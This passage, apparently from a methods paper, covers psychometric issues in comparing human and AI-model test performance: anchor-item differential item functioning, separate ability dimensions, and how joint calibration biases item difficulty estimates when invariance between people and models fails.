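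Suppose the anchors' undetected DIF has a standard deviation of 0.3 logits and is independent across items. The comparison is then typically off by about 0.09 logits with 12 anchors and 0.17 with three. If people's abilities have a standard deviation of one logit, these errors equal 1.3 and 2.6 IQ points. If all the anchors are off in the same direction, adding more won't help.

An analyst can also treat the diagram items as measuring a separate ability, as Gor and colleagues did with different kinds of quiz question, rather than as faulty. The analyst can then compare people and models on each ability, provided that these are the right abilities and every item depends on them in the same way in both groups. This takes more data, because each ability needs its own anchors and enough people and models at similar levels.

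There is also no longer a single ranking, because who is ahead overall depends on how much weight each ability gets. And adding an ability can account for almost any DIF, even DIF caused by a poor translation. So it is safer to name the abilities before looking at the results, as Zhou and colleagues did with their 18 rubrics.

Joint calibration puts people and models in one data set and estimates a single difficulty and discrimination for each item. Takayama and Shimizu developed a version for combining models that report probabilities with models that give only right or wrong answers. They state in a footnote that the prompts, settings and ways of extracting answers must be comparable, and that the items must be invariant across the groups. Their simulations assume comparable responses, so they do not show whether responses in real evaluations are comparable.

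Joint calibration can't repair a failure of invariance, because it assumes invariance holds. If it doesn't hold, an item's estimated difficulty falls between its difficulty for people and its difficulty for models, depending on the mix of the two in the data. Suppose every person and model has ability θ = 0, and an item has difficulty b = −1 for people and b = +1 for models. Its estimated difficulty is about −0.8 if 90% of the data set is people, and about +0.8 if 90% is models. A model's estimated ability could then change just because the researchers recruited more people. Estimating the difficulties from people's answers alone avoids this.
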